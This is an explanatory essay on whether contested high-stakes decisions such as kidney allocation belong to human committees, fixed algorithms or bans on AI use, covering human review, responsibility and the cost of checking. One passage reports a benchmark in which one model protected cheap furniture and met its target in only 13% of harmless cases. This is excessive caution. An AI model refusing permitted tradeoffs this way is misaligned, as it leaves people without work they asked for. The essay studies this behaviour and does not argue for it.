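# Who should make high-stakes decisions in the age of AI: human collective judgement, fixed decision algorithms, or bans on particular uses

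## What are the choices when people disagree about a decision made by AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions about who receives a donated organ, who gets a job and whom a weapon strikes. These decisions are high-stakes because an error seriously or irreversibly affects someone's life, liberty, health or livelihood. Many are also contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them partly because they weigh values differently. A more capable model may supply missing facts, but it will not by itself bring these people to agree, so they need a way to settle who or what makes the decision.

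People who disagree about a decision made by AI have broadly three choices. They can keep the decision in human hands and make it by collective judgement, where several people decide under a stated procedure, as in a jury, committee, citizens' assembly or legislature. They can agree on a fixed decision algorithm, which is a procedure that people settle and state before the cases arise and that someone then applies as written. The algorithm need not involve AI and can be as simple as a page of arithmetic, but it can't change itself, which rules out machine-learning systems that keep adjusting. Or they can ban (or "abolish") the use, which forbids AI for a stated purpose but leaves it lawful for others.

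### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one kidney is available for two patients. Patient A is 35, has waited 2 years and would gain 15 years of life from the transplant. Patient B is 62, has waited 7 years and would gain 7 years. People have disagreed about real policies for making such choices. At a public forum in St. Louis in January 2009, people strongly opposed a proposal to allocate American kidneys by the years of life a transplant would add.

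Two doctors might disagree about A and B because one thinks that B would gain 7 years and the other thinks 12. They disagree about facts, but they agree on what would prove one of them right. Records of past patients provide some evidence, though it is limited. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American waiting list, publishes a score that forecasts how long a recipient will live after a transplant. According to OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025), the score's accuracy on a standard measure is 0.69, where 0.5 means no predictive ability and 1.0 means perfect prediction. This means roughly that, given two past recipients, the score picks out the longer-lived one about 69 times in 100. A model with every available factor reaches only about 0.72. Years gained are even harder to estimate,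 because that also requires forecasting how long the patient would live without the kidney.

Now suppose both doctors accept the figures of 15 and 7. One would still give the kidney to A, who would gain eight more years of life from it than B would. The other objects to moving people up a queue for being young, and would give it to B, who has waited five years longer. The doctors disagree about values, so survival records can't settle the matter. Nor can anyone simply compute the answer. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Conitzer points out that moral reasoning has no framework as widely accepted as the precise mathematical ones that researchers share in logic, probability and game theory.

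In practice the two sorts of disagreement occur together, since a doctor who favours B may also find reasons to doubt the forecast for A. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same forecast.

### How much of the decision passes to the machine

According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), AI systems "increasingly support, influence and even make decisions with societal consequences". These are different roles. In the kidney case, a system that only supplies information would estimate the 15 and the 7 and leave the decision to the doctors. A system that recommends would suggest A, and a person could approve, change or reject the suggestion. This arrangement is human review, often called a "human in the loop", and a human decision that departs from what the system prescribed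 is an override. A system that decides would send the kidney to A without anyone's approval.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in these definitions. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and when this bias is strong enough, a recommendation is effectively a decision. Information can also steer a choice. If the screen shows how many years of life each patient would gain but not how many years each has waited, the doctors see only A's side of the argument.

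Conitzer describes a harder version of the problem. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors do not match them swap donors, and software searches for the best set of swaps. A committee could choose from a handful of workable plans proposed by the software, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially, so the software would first have to discard nearly all of them. It cannot do this sensibly without some way of weighing one patient's interests against another's. This difficulty does not arise with a single kidney and two patients, which is one reason to use such a simple example, but also a reason to be cautious about applying its lessons to larger allocations.

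### The three options at work

Under collective judgement, a hospital committee hears the case for each patient and votes. It can consider circumstances that no form records, such as the fact that B is the only carer for a disabled husband, and it can ask the doctors how sure they are of the forecasts. Neither patient can predict the vote, and a different committee might well have chosen the other patient.

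With a fixed decision algorithm, people settle their disagreements before it makes any decisions. They have to agree on value weights, which are numbers that express how much one consideration counts against another. For kidney transplants, the weights express how much a year of waiting counts against a year of life gained. Once people publish the weights, anyone can work out who gets the kidney.

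The American rules come close to this, and we can apply them to A and B. OPTN calculates a patient's survival score from age, years on dialysis, diabetes, and any earlier organ transplant. Assume that both patients have spent their whole wait on dialysis, that neither has diabetes or an earlier transplant, and that both are on the lists of hospitals near the donor. A's raw score is then about 0.82 and B's about 2.39, where a lower number means longer expected survival. In OPTN's worked examples, a raw score of 1.44 falls at the 18th percentile of the waiting list and one of 1.87 at the 32nd, so A is in the best 20% and B is not. Patients in that best 20% have priority for the kidneys expected to last longest, about a fifth of the total. If the kidney is one of these, A comes first. OPTN ranks patients for the other four fifths without the score, using points for waiting time, tissue matching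 and several other factors. If A and B are otherwise equal, B's longer wait puts B first for those kidneys.

So the answer depends on the kidney, and both doctors get part of what they wanted. The rule is a compromise between their values that people agreed on in advance.

The law or the hospital could ban the use of AI to choose between patients. This would leave open how to choose instead, which could be by committee, a formula on paper or a queue. Before December 2014 the American system was mostly first come, first served, and a queue like that would give the kidney to B. A narrow ban would stop AI from selecting the patient but allow it to forecast survival, while a wide one would forbid the forecast too, so doctors would have to rely on their own estimates.

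These options can be combined. A committee can write the formula, as when OPTN's kidney committee asked for a survival score with only four factors to keep it simple and transparent, and gave up very little accuracy. A hospital can ban AI from making the final choice and still use it for forecasts. Conitzer suggests that people commit to following a system's decisions but keep the power to overrule one when a supermajority of human judges agrees. The threshold is high because easy overruling would bring back the bias and openness to bribery that a settled policy helps to prevent.

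### Who chooses the option

Somebody has to choose each of these arrangements before it can be used. If a hospital's managers install a ranking system on their own authority, they have settled the general form of the matter between A and B, whatever the staff do afterwards. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few people now centrally make many of the consequential design choices in AI. In their account, the first collective decision is whether to authorise a system for the purpose at all, before anyone decides how it should work.

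Bachmann and colleagues approach disputed decisions through social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one choice. These aggregation rules include majority vote, the average and the median, and the theory examines which properties a rule can and cannot combine. Before a rule can be applied, someone must decide whose preferences count and for how much, such as whether patients on the waiting list should have more say than taxpayers, or surgeons more than either. Bachmann and colleagues want people to settle this democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. But someone must then decide who appoints the council, and at some point an existing institution has to make that decision.

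In the United States, disagreements about kidney allocation have gone to a specialist committee, which takes public comment and answers to a board. After the opposition in St. Louis, the committee turned to a scheme that matched the ages of donors and recipients. Critics replied that this would not comply with the Age Discrimination Act. The committee then drafted the present rules, which the board approved in June 2013. This process is slow and never quite finished. Work on a successor, "continuous distribution", which would replace the priority groups with a single combined score, halted in July 2025, according to committee minutes from OPTN (2025).

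### Human control as a principle

The idea that people should decide what to hand over to machines has appeared in AI policy statements for about a decade. An early and influential version is principle 16 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that came out of a conference that year at Asilomar in California. Under it, humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. Some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the list.

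It is hard to say what would violate this principle. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene argued that because people build AI systems, a human has in some sense delegated every decision such a system makes. Greene took the principle to mean that people should have consciously decided which decisions the machines make. Someone steering a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, which is acceptable because the person has knowingly left that to the robot. Delegation is harder to limit when systems behave flexibly. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add "but don't murder anybody", because both take it for granted. Greene wondered how one could delegate anything to an open-ended machine "without delegating everything". For example, a hospital that told an AI system to allocate its kidneys well would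 have left the system to settle whether years gained or years waited should matter more, perhaps without noticing.

The principle also doesn't define "humans". Both a citizens' assembly that adopts a formula after months of debate and a single manager who signs a contract with a software company would satisfy it. Nor does it specify how much control people must keep after they delegate a decision. In later debates, mostly about weapons, people have used the phrase "meaningful human control" for the requirement that a person understands and can actually determine what a system does. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that the need for such control depends on the decision, but warned that without it nobody may know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

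On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put human control at the centre of a diplomatic proposal. Nations should agree, Burnham told a committee of MPs, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four guardrails for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
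- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, with bad actors kept away from it.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" along these lines at the summit that November. Burnham conceded that waiting until the summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). American support is doubtful because President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as reported in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British government plans to seek the international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at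 home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Burnham did not discuss hospital waiting lists, and the call for control leaves open which everyday decisions, if any, must stay in human hands. Burnham said only that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI, not which people should make particular decisions, such as who should sit on a kidney committee. The meaning of "control" is the least settled part. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), Burnham asks for control "at every level" and presents the four points as the start of a conversation.

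Being able to tell when AI is "going wrong" makes sense for a system that attacks a computer network, but less so for a contested decision. If a system gives the kidney to A, one of the two doctors sees a fault and the other sees the system working properly. The Asilomar and British wordings may also have different implications here. A kidney formula that people chose together, and that nobody may override, fits the Asilomar principle well because humans decided how to delegate. It is much less clear whether it fits the British guardrail, which requires that people be able to step in.

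## Why leave a decision to people if a machine might decide it better?

People have little reason to keep some decisions for themselves. If an AI were clearly better than a doctor at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, most patients would want the AI. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) expects such tasks to develop as chess did. For a while a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins without human help. Schneier distinguishes these questions of fact from questions on which values conflict, and expects people to keep deciding the latter.

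The two doctors' disagreement over the kidney is about values, so better forecasts would not settle it. Anyone who wants people to decide between A and B therefore needs a reason that would hold even if forecasts were excellent. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five such reasons.

### There is no agreed moral theory to program

No moral theory is generally accepted, so a machine programmed with any one of them will apply one side's values to everybody. Simple formulas can also go badly wrong. Conitzer gives the example of a crude utilitarian program that kills a patient with a minor illness because the patient's organs would save several others.

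Doctors also lack an agreed moral theory, but they still make these decisions, and a machine could learn from what they do. Conitzer thinks this is perhaps the most promising approach for now. Developers could collect human judgements in one area, such as kidney allocation, or train a model on a very broad range of data. But human moral judgement is imperfect, and a machine that learns from it may learn its faults. Someone also has to decide whose judgements to collect. A reader commenting under Schneier's essay argued that once society decides how to combine its values, there is probably a best answer, which AI would find more easily than people. That may be right, but people who disagree about who should get a kidney can also disagree about how to combine their values.

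Even full agreement on values might not settle how much weight each should get. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Wang (2025) imagines experts who agree on all the relevant values and have no doubts about them. They could still agree that no single set of exact weights is correct. It would be strange, for example, to insist that efficiency and fairness count exactly 50:50.

I think this argument counts against letting a machine or its programmers choose the value weights, but not against letting a machine apply weights that people have chosen.

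### Hard choices

One person can face a similar difficulty without disagreeing with anybody. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued for some 20 years that two options can be neither better nor worse than each other, and not equal either. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates the argument with someone choosing between careers in accounting and music:

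1. Neither career is better overall. Accounting offers more financial security, and music offers more artistic pleasure.
2. The accounting job with an extra $500 a year is better than the same job without it.
3. If the two careers were exactly equal, the extra $500 would make accounting better than music.
4. But it doesn't. Someone torn between the two can remain just as torn after the raise.

So the careers were not equal to begin with. In symbols, X ≻ Y means "X is better than Y" and X ∼ Y means "X and Y are equal". If X⁺ ≻ X and X ∼ Y, then X⁺ ≻ Y. Anyone who accepts X⁺ ≻ X but denies X⁺ ≻ Y must reject X ∼ Y. Chang calls such options "on a par".

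The same test works for the kidney. Suppose a doctor thinks that neither patient has the better claim, and then learns that A would gain 15 years and one month instead of 15 years. If the two claims were equal, the extra month would make A's the better claim, so a doctor who still can't choose doesn't regard them as equal.

Some philosophers reply that one option is better and the chooser just doesn't know which. Wang describes this as a minority view and rejects it with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. Even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard.

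A machine could easily make a hard choice for us, but Kozlovski argues that by accepting its answer we would give up some of our power to decide what we value. In ordinary decisions we look for the best answer. In a hard choice the options are on a par, so the reasons for each do not settle it, and the person has to make a commitment, which then creates new reasons. Someone who chooses music, for example, becomes a person who puts artistic pleasure ahead of security. Kozlovski applies this to societies too, which must decide whether to put the worst off first or those who would benefit most.

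But if neither option is better, no choice between them can be a mistake, and it seems harmless to let a coin or a machine pick. Wang accepts this for small matters, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but thinks a coin toss would often be out of place in a choice like the student's. Deciding who gets the kidney is just as serious, yet a coin has some merit there because it gives both patients the same chance and can't be bribed. Authorship is also an awkward reason to prefer a doctor. Kozlovski's musician is choosing how to live, but most of us would rather a doctor didn't use B's treatment to express a personal commitment. The argument is more convincing when the author is the public and the choice is a policy.

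Over thousands of cases, though, a fair coin favours no group, while a machine that ranks patients by adding up weighted considerations will favour the same kind of patient every time, however close the totals are. Picking between nearly equal patients looks harmless in one case, but across many it becomes a policy, and perhaps one that nobody chose.

Wang argues that systems of this kind can't recognise a hard choice, because a weighted total always produces either a winner or a tie. One possible remedy is to give the system several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could hold, and to let it choose only when every set favours the same option. If one set counts a year of waiting the same as a year of life gained, A scores 15 + 2 = 17 and B scores 7 + 7 = 14. If another counts a year of waiting double, A scores 19 and B scores 21. The two sets rank A and B differently, so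 the system would report a hard choice. Another half-year of life gained would raise A's scores to 17.5 and 19.5, but the rankings would still differ, as they should under the small-improvement argument. Wang has not built such a system, and someone would still have to decide which weights are reasonable.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

When a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and the machine's makers and users may be unable to foresee or control what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied it to autonomous weapons and gave reasons against holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible for a war crime.

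The law could assign responsibility for a machine's decisions by making a hospital liable for whatever its software decides, much as employers are liable for many of their employees' mistakes. Injured patients would then get compensation. But if the software gives a kidney to patient A instead of patient B and has made no mistake, B has no claim to compensation and may still feel that somebody owes B an explanation.

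The philosopher Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that some decisions should be made by a person even when a machine's decision would be correct. When a judge imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision by someone who understands what it means for that person's life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" of the decision. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. Doctors and judges owe it all the more because they already have duties to the particular patient or defendant. An official who only reports a system's output, even a correct one, has not taken responsibility for the decision.

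Many human deciders don't meet this standard. An overworked official can get through a pile of files without thinking about the people in them. Susienka's other complaint, that an AI system judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, also applies to doctors, whose forecasts for a patient depend on past patients. The argument supports leaving the decision to a conscientious person who has time for the case, but often no such person is available.

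Adding a person to the process can also make things worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns of "largely totemic humans" whose main role is "soaking up fault". A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve the software's choice of A is in this position. If the doctor could not realistically have chosen B, blaming the doctor does not close the responsibility gap.

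### People should have a say in the values they live under

A contested decision imposes somebody's values on people who may reject them. Those people have a claim to help form the values. A system that takes its values from its developers or its training data gives them no such role, so it should not make the decision.

Susienka cites the philosopher John Dewey in support of this. Dewey wrote in 1937 that democracy needs "every mature human being" to help form the values that people live by together. He thought democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Susienka adds that people who apply a rule to particular cases keep asking whether it is a good rule. A judge who must impose a sentence may come to think it too harsh, and a jury may refuse to convict. A system that only predicts what the law requires would not evaluate whether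 the law is good.

A machine could consult people more thoroughly than any government does, by surveying everyone or inferring their preferences from their data, and then act on the result. Patients have far less say than that over who sits on a hospital committee. Susienka answers that people whose preferences a system collects are not taking part in anything. They may stop learning from one another's experience and stop feeling responsible for what their society does. Susienka offers no direct evidence for this prediction. The philosopher John Harris raised a different objection to the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. He pointed out, correctly, that a preference for killing one person over another does not become moral because millions share it, though the same applies to preferences expressed in elections.

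The argument from legitimacy seems to me the strongest of the five for decisions like kidney allocation, but it doesn't require people to decide each case. If the public debated and adopted the weights that a machine then applied, the people bound by those values would have had a say in choosing them.

### A right to a human decision

Some writers go further and claim that each person has a right to a human decision. Susienka argues that human dignity requires whoever makes a life-changing decision about people to recognise them as moral equals, which only a moral agent can do. On this view, AI systems can pursue goals, but they can't take moral responsibility or share in human vulnerability. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if the machine would reach the same conclusion as the experts, but would leave the exact scope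 of the right to public debate.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the law professor Aziz Huq, finds the case for such a right weak, so Susienka's listing of Huq among its advocates is misleading. Human decisions may be affected by prejudice or a bad day, and Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. But the law scholars Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, quote Huq as writing that machine decisions are "not presently appropriate" where ethical questions are involved.

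Susienka anticipates the point about fairness, arguing that even if an AI court tried every defendant and so treated them all alike, it would not recognise any of them as a person. I don't know how to weigh this against accuracy, and defendants would probably differ. Some would gladly give up recognition for a lower risk of prejudice, which suggests that people should be able to waive the right, if it exists. Waiving it is simple when a decision concerns one defendant, but much harder when patients A and B need the same kidney, because A may want the algorithm to decide and B may want a doctor to.

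### The case against human judgement

All these arguments would be much less appealing if people decided badly enough, and there is a lot of evidence that they often do. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in nearly all of the 20 or so studies he reviewed. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, which found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The statistical methods clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, while the experts clearly won in at most 16%.

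People are also inconsistent. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* is a satire about a proposal to replace algorithms with human decision-makers, but the evidence it cites is real. When pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two judgements had a correlation of only 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Programmers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71%.

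The satire also casts doubt on the reasons people give, which matters to anyone who wants a person to answer for a decision. The researcher Michael Gazzaniga studied a patient whose brain halves had been surgically separated to treat severe epilepsy. He showed a snowy scene to the half that controls the left hand and a chicken claw to the half that speaks. The left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This is an extreme case, but other experiments also suggest that people often judge first and find their reasons afterwards.

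Solove and Matsumi call the argument that such evidence justifies automation the "Awful Human Argument". They accept that human decisions are often awful, but deny that algorithms make the same decisions without the faults. Algorithms need data in a form they can process, so they favour what is easy to measure. A university that admitted students only on grades and test scores could be very consistent, but it would miss applicants with unusual experience and couldn't balance the class as a whole. Quantities can also distract people from questions of value. Lawyers can argue at length about how well a tool predicts reoffending without ever asking how much the risk of reoffending should add to a sentence.

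Solove and Matsumi also question what "accurate" means here. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but no fact makes seven years the correct sentence. This limits what we can conclude from Meehl's and Grove's reviews. Researchers in those studies could check predictions against what later happened, such as whether a patient relapsed. Their results are a good reason to let a formula forecast how long A and B will live, but we can't use them to decide how many years of waiting are worth a year of life.

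Solove and Matsumi are less convincing when they defend the inconsistency of human decisions. They argue that a biased person decides relatively few cases and applies the bias unevenly, while a biased algorithm applies it every time and on a large scale. That may be right across a whole society, but it does little for a defendant who is assigned a harsh judge. An auditor can also test an algorithm on thousands of invented cases, which nobody can do with a judge. Their claim that machines cannot make value judgements now needs qualifying too, because, as Wang points out, an advanced language model can say that a choice is hard and explain which option is better by which standard. Researchers can test whether it then chooses as people would.

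### People and language models choose between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cases from earlier experiments in which people had chosen between two patients for a single kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many people depended on them. There were 14 pairs of patients, and each model received the full set 60 times.

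The models mostly agreed with the human majority when the patients differed in only one respect, such as age. The exception was the number of dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across all the cases, 17.31% of human responses went against the majority choice, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3.3, the lowest of the models, and 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest.

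That gap needs careful reading, because asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than like asking 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that this is the comparison that matters, because in practice an institution would put its questions to one system repeatedly. I find that persuasive as a point about policy. If one model advised every hospital, a minority view that many people hold would almost disappear from the decisions.

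A second experiment used eight types of patient, each young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and healthy or recovering from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient was a heavy drinker recovering from cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health.

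Where one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models made the same one. The researchers also looked at cases that earlier work had found to divide people. In these, most models often chose differently from the human majority, giving more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and less to time on the waiting list. This resembles the disagreement about A and B, and suggests that these models would favour A more than the public would.

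Dickerson and colleagues tested for hesitation by repeating the 14 cases with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it across most of the cases, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

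Training helped, but only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of these, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77% when there was no coin, and from 45% to 66% when there was one. A simple decision tree, a statistical method far older than language models, did about as well. The trained models did start to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin.

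The experiment is limited because its cases leave out nearly all medical detail, its participants came mainly from rich Western countries, and newer models may behave differently. Wang would add that choosing the coin doesn't show why someone hesitates. The person might think the patients are equal, or on a par, or might want to know more.

Hesitation is useful mainly as a signal that a case needs more thought or other people's views. It has no value in itself, and delay can do harm, since a kidney lasts only a day or so outside the body and somebody has to receive it. Schneier suggests that people could work out the rules and let machines apply them, with the machines returning the hard cases to people, but a system that almost never hesitates will return almost none.

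### One person or several?

One person is enough to satisfy some of these arguments. A right to a human decision requires only one human, and a doctor who decides alone between A and B can explain the decision to both of them and answer for it. A large body may do this worse. Susienka warns that recognition fails when responsibility is spread so widely that nobody feels it.

Legitimacy requires more than having a human decide. B has no more say in the doctor's values than in the programmer's, so replacing the programmer with the doctor doesn't make the decision more legitimate for B. Without an agreed moral theory, the doctor is also no better placed than the programmer to know the right weights. The argument from authorship depends on whose choice it is. People should choose their own careers, but everyone who might give or need a kidney should decide the rules for sharing out donated ones.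 The evidence on inconsistency is another reason not to rely on one person, since a patient's fate may depend on who is on duty, but showing that groups judge better takes separate evidence.

A hospital could try to satisfy both kinds of argument by having the public set the weights and a doctor make the final decision, but the two can conflict. If the doctor must follow the weights, the doctor can explain the decision to B but can't really answer for the values behind it. If the doctor may depart from the weights, the public has less say.

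## How is convenience weighed against safety?

Human decisions take time and money. A doctor who spends 20 minutes checking software's recommendations for two patients can't see anyone else in that time. Institutions therefore have a constant incentive to let the machine decide, and they sometimes give up safety to save effort. But convenience and safety don't always conflict, because a machine can be the safer choice and a slow human check can do harm.

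### Seven reasons to automate

Conitzer gives seven reasons why people might automate decisions with a moral component, and considers whether a person could still review the result in each case.

| Reason | Example | Can a person review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car must brake hard or swerve around an accident | No, so nothing limits how bad the result can be |
| Scale | A website chooses which of millions of users see a sensitive advert | Yes, by checking samples |
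| Complex optimisation | Software searches for the best set of swaps in a kidney exchange | Yes, by comparing its plan with a human one |
| Better world models | A system predicts a drug's effects better than doctors can | Only partly, because people may not understand its reasons |
| Transparency of process | A stated policy, which nobody can bribe, allocates scarce organs | Yes, but overruling it removes much of the benefit |
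| Poor human judgement in some conditions | A program holds back an email that its user writes while drunk | Sometimes, if another person can look quickly |
| Cost | AI answers most calls to a government health hotline | Yes, by checking samples |

Only scale and cost are about convenience in the ordinary sense. The other five reasons rest on the claim that people would decide too late or make worse decisions. Conitzer doesn't argue that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in any of these examples, and means the list to help opponents of automation too.

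Human review is hardest when decisions must be made quickly. In a self-driving car, handing control back to a passenger who has not been watching the road does little good, so someone must decide in advance how the car will behave. Researchers have put dilemmas about crashes to a public vote. Conitzer mentions a more drastic option, which is that perhaps we should not have self-driving cars at all.

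When AI is used to handle scale or reduce cost, people have time to review its decisions afterwards, and Conitzer recommends checking more often as the individual decisions become more important. This limits the total damage, but it does little for someone whose case is not sampled or is reviewed only after the harm is done.

For a kidney exchange, Conitzer suggests comparing the software's plan with a human one each time to make sure the software's is better. That is easy if "better" means more transplants. If one plan helps more patients and the other helps younger ones, the reviewers first have to agree on what "better" means.

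Better world models create a different difficulty. Researchers can test a drug proposed by an AI system in a randomised trial before anyone relies on it, but a doctor treating a single patient can only accept or reject the treatment the system proposes. The system may be unable to explain its reasons in words, or the doctor may be too tired to study them. Conitzer considers the risk significantly higher in the doctor's case.

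In the hotline example, the AI itself can end up weighing cost against safety. Conitzer supposes that callers would be better off speaking to a trained person but that there are few such people, so the AI has to decide which callers reach one. The government might spend the savings on preventive health campaigns, so the arrangement could still do good overall, though not necessarily for the person who called.

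*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle conflicts of this kind. It put each model in charge of something like a farm and gave it a choice between an option that met its target but harmed people and a safe option that missed the target. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it. GPT-4o avoided harming people in 44% of cases and met the target in 97% of the control cases. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96% of cases but met the target in only 13% of the control cases, because it protected the furniture too. When the researchers asked the models directly which options were harmful, their answers matched people's, so the failure lay in their priorities. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the design is still useful because it measures excessive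 caution as well as recklessness, and a hotline could suffer from either.

### When does human review pay?

A simple break-even calculation shows when it is worth having a person check every output. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the machine's error rate.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them.
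- *H* is the harm that an error does, in dollars.
- *r* is the cost of reviewing one case.

Review prevents *p·c* errors per case and adds *(1 − p)·f* new ones. If both kinds do the same harm, it pays when

(*p·c* − (1 − *p*)·*f*)·*H* > *r*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches half of its errors and spoils 0.5% of its correct outputs, and each review costs $20. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors and the reviewer catches 100 of them. The reviewer also spoils 49 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so review prevents a net 51 errors. The reviews cost $200,000, or about $3,900 for each error prevented. Review is therefore worth the cost only if an error does more than about $3,900 of harm.

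The result depends heavily on *c*, which experimenters have measured in several fields. The table keeps the other figures fixed.

| Share of errors caught (*c*) | Net errors avoided in 10,000 cases | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 151 | $1,325 |
| 75% | 101 | $1,980 |
| 50% | 51 | $3,920 |
| 30% | 11 | $18,200 |
| 25% | 1 | $200,000 |
| 20% | −9 | It never pays |

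Below a catch rate of 24.5%, the reviewer does more harm than good, even if the review is free. Raising the stakes does not help, because a larger *H* also makes the reviewer's mistakes more harmful. An institution that adds a careless reviewer to a high-stakes decision probably makes that decision less safe.

More accurate machines also make review harder to justify. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% and the reviewer stays the same, the reviewer catches 50 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 49.5. Review is then worth paying for only if an error costs more than $400,000. A software update may therefore make a reviewer no longer worth paying.

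In the kidney case, the formula works only for the part of the decision that has a right answer. A reviewer may notice that someone has entered the wrong blood group, and since that mistake could kill a patient, the check is well worth $20 if the reviewer is competent. But whether choosing A is an error depends on the weights, so *p* has no agreed value until people settle them.

### What the calculation leaves out

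The formula uses the average harm per error. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each and the last one causes a death. If we value a death at $10 million, the average harm is about $10,100, so the formula gives this system the same result as one whose every error costs $10,100. People can refund money or reopen a case, but they can't return a transplanted kidney. One sensible remedy is to review every decision that nobody can undo, whatever the average harm.

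The formula also holds only if reviewers correct errors one at a time. An error rate of 2% might mean 200 scattered mistakes in 10,000 cases, or that the software mishandles every patient with a particular rare condition. In the second situation, a reviewer who notices the pattern once can stop later errors. If the fault affects 2% of cases and a reviewer recognises it half the time, each case in a random sample has a 1% chance of exposing it. A sample of 100 cases exposes it about 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95%. At $20 each, 300 reviews cost $6,000, compared with $200,000 for checking all 10,000 cases. This is a good argument for sampling, provided the reviewers don't miss the same errors as the software and somebody has the power to switch the system off.

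The formula also leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. A hospital that drops human review saves *r*, while its patients bear *H*, so its managers may find the trade attractive when the patients would not. The formula also gives the same result for two systems with the same error rate, even if one spreads its errors evenly and the other makes nearly all of them on patients who speak little English.

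The formula doesn't include legitimacy. Patient B may object that nobody asked the public about the weights. That objection stands even if the machine never makes a mistake, and a reviewer who catches nothing doesn't answer it.

### Delay also costs lives

The formula counts the money spent on review but not the time it can take. Waiting for a safer machine can take time too. The best-known attempt to measure the effects of such delays is RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe self-driving cars should be before companies may sell them. More than 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2016.

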